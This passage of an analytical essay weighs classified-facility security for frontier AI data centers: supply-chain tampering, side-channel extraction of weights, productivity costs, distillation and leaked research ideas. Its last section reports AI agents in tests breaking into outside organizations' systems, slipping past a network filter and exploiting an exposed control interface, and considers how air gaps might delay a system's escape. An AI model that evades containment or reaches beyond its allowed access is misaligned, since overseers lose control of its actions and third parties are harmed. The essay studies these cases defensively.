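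ICD 705 was designed for rooms where people read, discuss and store secrets. A hall with tens of thousands of chips has other weak points. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, which have deep access to servers. If someone altered a controller before delivery, it would pass through the facility's physical security as ordinary equipment. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to final installation. No builder could do that by 2029, and Harris and Harris say that moving the critical supply chains would take years.

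They also found a danger that secrecy rules barely address. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators, who concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable the $2 billion facility for at least six months. The published version leaves out the method. One operator thought cheap additions would block the simplest versions of the attack, but a company could follow every secrecy rule without installing them.

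The threat from stray signals is the hardest part to judge. The usual assumption is that a model is too large to steal by eavesdropping, so shielding mainly protects encryption keys and conversations. Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states could extract weights directly from stray signals under certain conditions. They saw a demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone. But an architecture contains far less information than the weights, and the passage that might support the claim about weights is redacted. The shielded racks in the SL5 Standard are well worth their price if states can extract weights this way, but otherwise companies would be paying for extensive shielding against an attack that doesn't work.

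RAND found the same disagreement among the 20 experts it consulted for its 2026 report on research ideas. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding, soundproofing and special compartmented facilities were necessary or worth the money. Those with an intelligence background mostly considered them essential for defending against states. An outsider can't easily tell whether the intelligence experts know about attacks that the others have never seen or are recommending what they are used to.

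Government involvement can even create new vulnerabilities. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that joint work between AI companies and national laboratories increases exposure to cyberattack where the partners' security is uneven. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a national AI project would probably need more protection than most SCIFs offer.

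So the third premise is too strong in the form that Aschenbrenner and others need. Rules for classified facilities would make several kinds of theft much harder, but they wouldn't be enough without controls on chips, software and outgoing data, the areas where those rules cover AI least.

### What the rules would cost in speed

Aschenbrenner argues that even if security slowed American research by 10 percent, keeping 90 percent of the progress as a national advantage would be better than keeping none because a rival had stolen everything.

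The 10 percent figure is an illustration, and nobody in this debate seems to have measured the real one. The comparison also assumes that the new security would cut the chance of theft from 100 percent to zero, and a smaller reduction would make the answer less obvious.

Suppose that a country leads by 12 months, that theft would wipe out the lead, and that strict security slows research by 10 percent for two years. The slowdown costs 2.4 months, leaving a lead of 9.6. If security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent, the expected lead is

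0.80 × 9.6 ≈ 7.7 months,

compared with 0.50 × 12 = 6 months without it. The table varies the invented numbers. Its last column gives the slowdown at which security stops being worthwhile.

| Lead at the start | Chance of theft without strict security | Chance with it | Expected lead without it | Expected lead with it | Largest worthwhile slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 20% | 6.0 months | 7.7 months | 19% |
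| 12 months | 30% | 20% | 8.4 months | 7.7 months | 6% |
| 4 months | 50% | 20% | 2.0 months | 1.3 months | 6% |

A 10 percent slowdown is worthwhile in the first row but not in the other two. The calculation leaves out sabotage and terrorism, and the need to prevent them could justify security measures even where those measures shorten the lead. The missing measurement still matters, because a government that required SL5 would be assuming that the slowdown was closer to 5 percent than to 25, with little evidence either way.

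Descriptions of daily work under these rules suggest that the burden could be heavy. To protect ideas at the fourth level of its 2026 scale, RAND would have a company restrict foreign travel, require staff to report relationships, review their social media posts and allow remote work only from approved fixed locations. The company would also have to forbid AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. That would be a serious loss, since insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was already writing as much as half of their lab's code in February 2025, though the company could run its own assistant inside the isolated network. At the fifth level, staff would work on protected ideas only at approved sites, possibly with living quarters attached, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

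Thiergart doubts that AI companies could work this way, although she leads the effort to make SL5 possible. She said in 2025 that extreme compartmentalization would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She also considered government clearances too slow for the industry and thought it would be extremely hard to persuade frontier engineers to move to a remote desert site.

Hiring is a related problem, because stricter vetting could drive away some of the researchers whose work it is meant to protect. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the lab's researchers were born abroad. Harris and Harris say that China pressures people with relatives or property there, including some US citizens, and they want much more intrusive vetting. They also want to expand an existing program that lets national laboratories hire foreign experts. Thiergart argues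 that the United States should treat anyone who wants to help and can pass a newly designed check as an asset.

Requiring signed code and escorts causes shorter but more frequent delays. A researcher studying a model's internals might make ten quick changes in an afternoon, each based on the last result. In a Weight Enclave, each change would have to be tested and signed first. A one-minute wait per change would be a nuisance, but a half-day wait would stretch the afternoon's work to a week. Hardware also fails so often that repair technicians might need an escort every day.

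Some of this friction is probably avoidable. Harris and Harris propose tools to make high-security research more convenient, and they think usable prototypes could be ready within a year. Aschenbrenner argues that starting gradually would hurt less than a sudden crackdown later. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support testing the measures on one research team and timing its work before imposing them on a whole company.

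Working under classified-facility rules is easier for outside auditors than for researchers, because an auditor may need the room for only a few weeks, while a researcher would work there for an entire career. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a LessWrong post on giving auditors secure access to models, describes SCIFs as cheap for the security they provide. It names maintenance and inconvenience as the two main drawbacks and leaves a detailed cost estimate for later.

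An air gap creates a different kind of problem, because a disconnected data center can't serve the public, however convenient its software is. Aschenbrenner insists on full isolation for the data centers that run models as well as for those that train them. He expects the data centers that run models to be much larger and to end up running automated researchers, so a thief could find the same weights there. But companies also make their money by serving customers from those data centers. RAND's secure inference data center gives up general use for this reason, and Thiergart listed whether companies could keep serving models at all under SL5 as an open question.

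The fourth premise may hold for a company that uses its best model only for its own research. But SL5 could cost a company most of its revenue if it depends on selling access to its best model.

### Starting years ahead

Long lead times are the best-supported part of the argument. An AI security expert told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years. A company that began in April 2025, when their report came out, would finish between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The same expert thought SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

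Shielding has to be planned before a data center is built. Designers must set the distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment, and Harris and Harris conclude that nobody can bring an existing data center up to suitable TEMPEST standards. Chips take even longer to plan, and in early 2025 designers were already finishing the accelerators for 2026 and beyond. A new gas power plant of several hundred megawatts took five to seven years, although Harris and Harris thought it could take just over two without permitting and supply delays.

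RAND similarly concludes that a company can't quickly create a pipeline of vetted staff or a set of trusted suppliers, and that facilities at the highest level could take years to build and accredit.

It is hard to know when a secure data center will be needed and what to put in it. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and public evidence doesn't settle whether he was right. Chinese developers have built strong models, but they could have done so through their own research, distillation, theft or some mixture. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts with dates attached more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Dubach writes that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

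A company that builds early also has to guess at the rules, because Thiergart and colleagues expect the SL5 Standard to change significantly.

Harris and Harris reply that early spending wouldn't be wasted, because there will always be demand for more power, chips and data centers. That is true of power and chips, but much less so of shielded racks, mantraps and spare encryptors, which ordinary customers wouldn't pay extra for. Harris and Harris are more persuasive when they suggest starting with prototypes. A single chip, or a group of eight with a simulated network, is enough for a skilled team to attack, and the designers can fix what the team finds before construction begins. A developer could do this now without deciding whether it will ever need SL5.

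### If open models are only months behind

A stolen model loses value as other models catch up. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek's 2025 model and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as close to the American frontier at far lower cost. If a free model will match today's best one in four months, it seems odd to spend billions of dollars guarding the best model's weights for years.

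This objection means that a company needs less security. The earlier example limited outgoing data to 63 kilobytes per second so that stealing the whole 2-terabyte model would take a year. If the model will be ordinary in four months, the limit only has to make theft take that long. It can then be three times higher, about 190 kilobytes per second, and the enclave can support around 950 AI agents at once instead of 320. A company could set the limit by how long it expects its lead to last, and lower it if the lead grows.

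But the gap between public models understates what a thief could gain from a private one. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing anything comparable, and rivals can't query it during that time. If followers keep up partly through distillation, they could also fall further behind once developers learned to prevent it.

The American agencies think distillation matters a great deal. According to Help Net Security, they say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, using pools of paid accounts and resellers that hide where requests come from. Anthropic similarly accused three Chinese labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

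The agencies recommend checking customers' identities, monitoring accounts more closely and deliberately changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. These measures all apply where companies sell access to their models, not at the data center. Better account checks still wouldn't stop someone from buying old conversations from legitimate users, which Tom's Hardware describes as a harder problem. For a model already on public sale, a company might gain more by spending money to detect fake customers than by spending it on physical security.

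Another reply, from Thiergart, is that security matters even if China has caught up. Two rivals with equally good models have a strong motive to sabotage each other, especially once those models do most of the research and a delay of a few weeks might be impossible to make up. This is a sound reason to protect an AI company, but it calls for less emphasis on slowing theft and more on keeping the machines running correctly, through measures such as spare power equipment, trusted chips and checks on training data.

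### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A thief may not need the weights if they can steal the methods and know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers these, from ways of cleaning data to new designs. A thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers can use a stolen method in every later model, whereas stolen weights give them only one model, though it works immediately.

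These methods are worth a lot. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. At the historical rate, a tenfold gain takes

log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months,

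so a ten-minute conversation could be worth more than two years of ordinary progress. Few ideas can be that good, but a physical limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop even one of them.

RAND's experts were most worried about people, including former employees and staff who say too much at conferences or parties. They thought even amateurs could exploit some of these weaknesses. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had emailed job offers to nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper. Companies also expose some ideas by selling products that use them. For example, once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, others know that the approach works.

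Classified-facility rules suit this problem better than they suit the theft of weights. Soundproof walls, phone bans and need-to-know lists are meant to stop people from leaking information in conversation or on paper. Aschenbrenner gives an example from the 1940s, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld measurements suggesting that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists, who did not have his result, relied on a mistaken measurement of their own and turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner argues that this doomed their bomb program.

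He thinks similar secrecy is possible today because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the full details of a given breakthrough. RAND's scheme also centers on compartments. But AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and Thiergart considers extreme separation impractical. RAND's experts were divided on the same issue. Those who wanted strong measures generally accepted that the drawbacks were serious, and those who stressed the drawbacks generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the measures were worth the disruption.

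A sensible company would probably protect only a few ideas under classified-facility rules and let the rest circulate. Guarding model weights would still be useful, but it wouldn't preserve a technological lead if the methods behind the next model were widely known in the industry.

### Government control and smaller firms

Government-grade security could also give the government power over the companies it protects. An agency that grants clearances influences whom a company may employ, and an agency that accredits the building can withdraw the accreditation. Officials could use these powers only for security, or to press a company over how its models behave and who may buy them.

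Some supporters would welcome a larger government role. A researcher at one lab quietly asked Harris and Harris to recommend nationalizing frontier research. Harris and Harris didn't adopt the idea, but they warn that superintelligence would concentrate power in a way that existing checks weren't designed for, and they want safeguards like those on the use of nuclear weapons. Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government takeover depends on several assumptions, including that the AI remains controllable.

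A private standard such as SL5 avoids some of this danger but has no outside check. A better compromise might be an independent inspector with a legal mandate to examine doors, chips and access records, but no authority over what the company researches or sells.

Strict security requirements are harder for smaller companies to meet, because much of the cost doesn't shrink with the company. RAND's 2024 measures for SL4 call for about 100 security staff, which is 2 percent of the workforce at a company with 5,000 employees and half at a company with 200. Requiring such measures of everyone who trains an AI model would therefore protect the largest developers from competition.

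Lawmakers could limit the requirement to models above a high capability threshold, as the SL5 Standard does with its covered models. This would exempt most startups, but not a small company about to build a frontier model. The government could rent such a company space in a shared secure facility. The government would then be the company's landlord, inspector and perhaps customer, which again raises the concern about government control.

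### The agents that left their test environments

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributed its cases to misconfigured tests. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

Harris and Harris describe similar behavior in an earlier test, in which OpenAI's o1-preview model was given a broken exercise, found a control interface the testers had left exposed, and used it to get around the problem. The 2026 cases were more serious because the agents reached parties outside the tests.

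Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that developers should test potentially uncontrolled systems on air-gapped machines first. The incidents support this, but most of the rules for classified facilities wouldn't have helped.

| Rule | Would it have mattered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Yes | An agent can't break into an organization that it has no route to |
| Only signed code may run | Partly | It could block tools that an agent writes for itself, but not misuse of approved ones |
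| Security logs leave through a data diode | Mostly afterward | Investigators would have a record that the agent couldn't alter |
| A physical limit on outgoing data | Very little | Breaking into a system can take far less data than copying a model |
| Shielded and soundproof walls | No | The agents used computer networks |
| Guards, clearances and escorts | No | The agents were already running on the developers' machines |

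The first rule would work only if the test were actually cut off from the internet. A filter meant to block internet access can have a gap, and a tester can connect the wrong machine. Unplugging the network cable is more reliable than a filter, and an inspector can check it. A SCIF inspector who checked only the walls and alarms would miss a badly configured test.

Isolation also wouldn't protect other machines on the same closed network from an AI agent running there. If a company kept its weights on that network, the agent could attack the systems that guard them. Separating the Weight Enclaves from the rest of the SL5 Network is therefore more valuable than it would be if human spies were the only threat. Thiergart hopes such an arrangement would delay a superintelligent system's escape, but doesn't expect any to hold one forever.

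A company could adopt this part of the program quickly and fairly cheaply by running its riskiest tests on a disconnected cluster with a simulated internet, in an ordinary building with ordinary staff. The tests would be less realistic and might miss some of what an agent would do on the real internet. Once the company released the agent, customers would run it on connected machines around the world, where the data center's rules would not apply.
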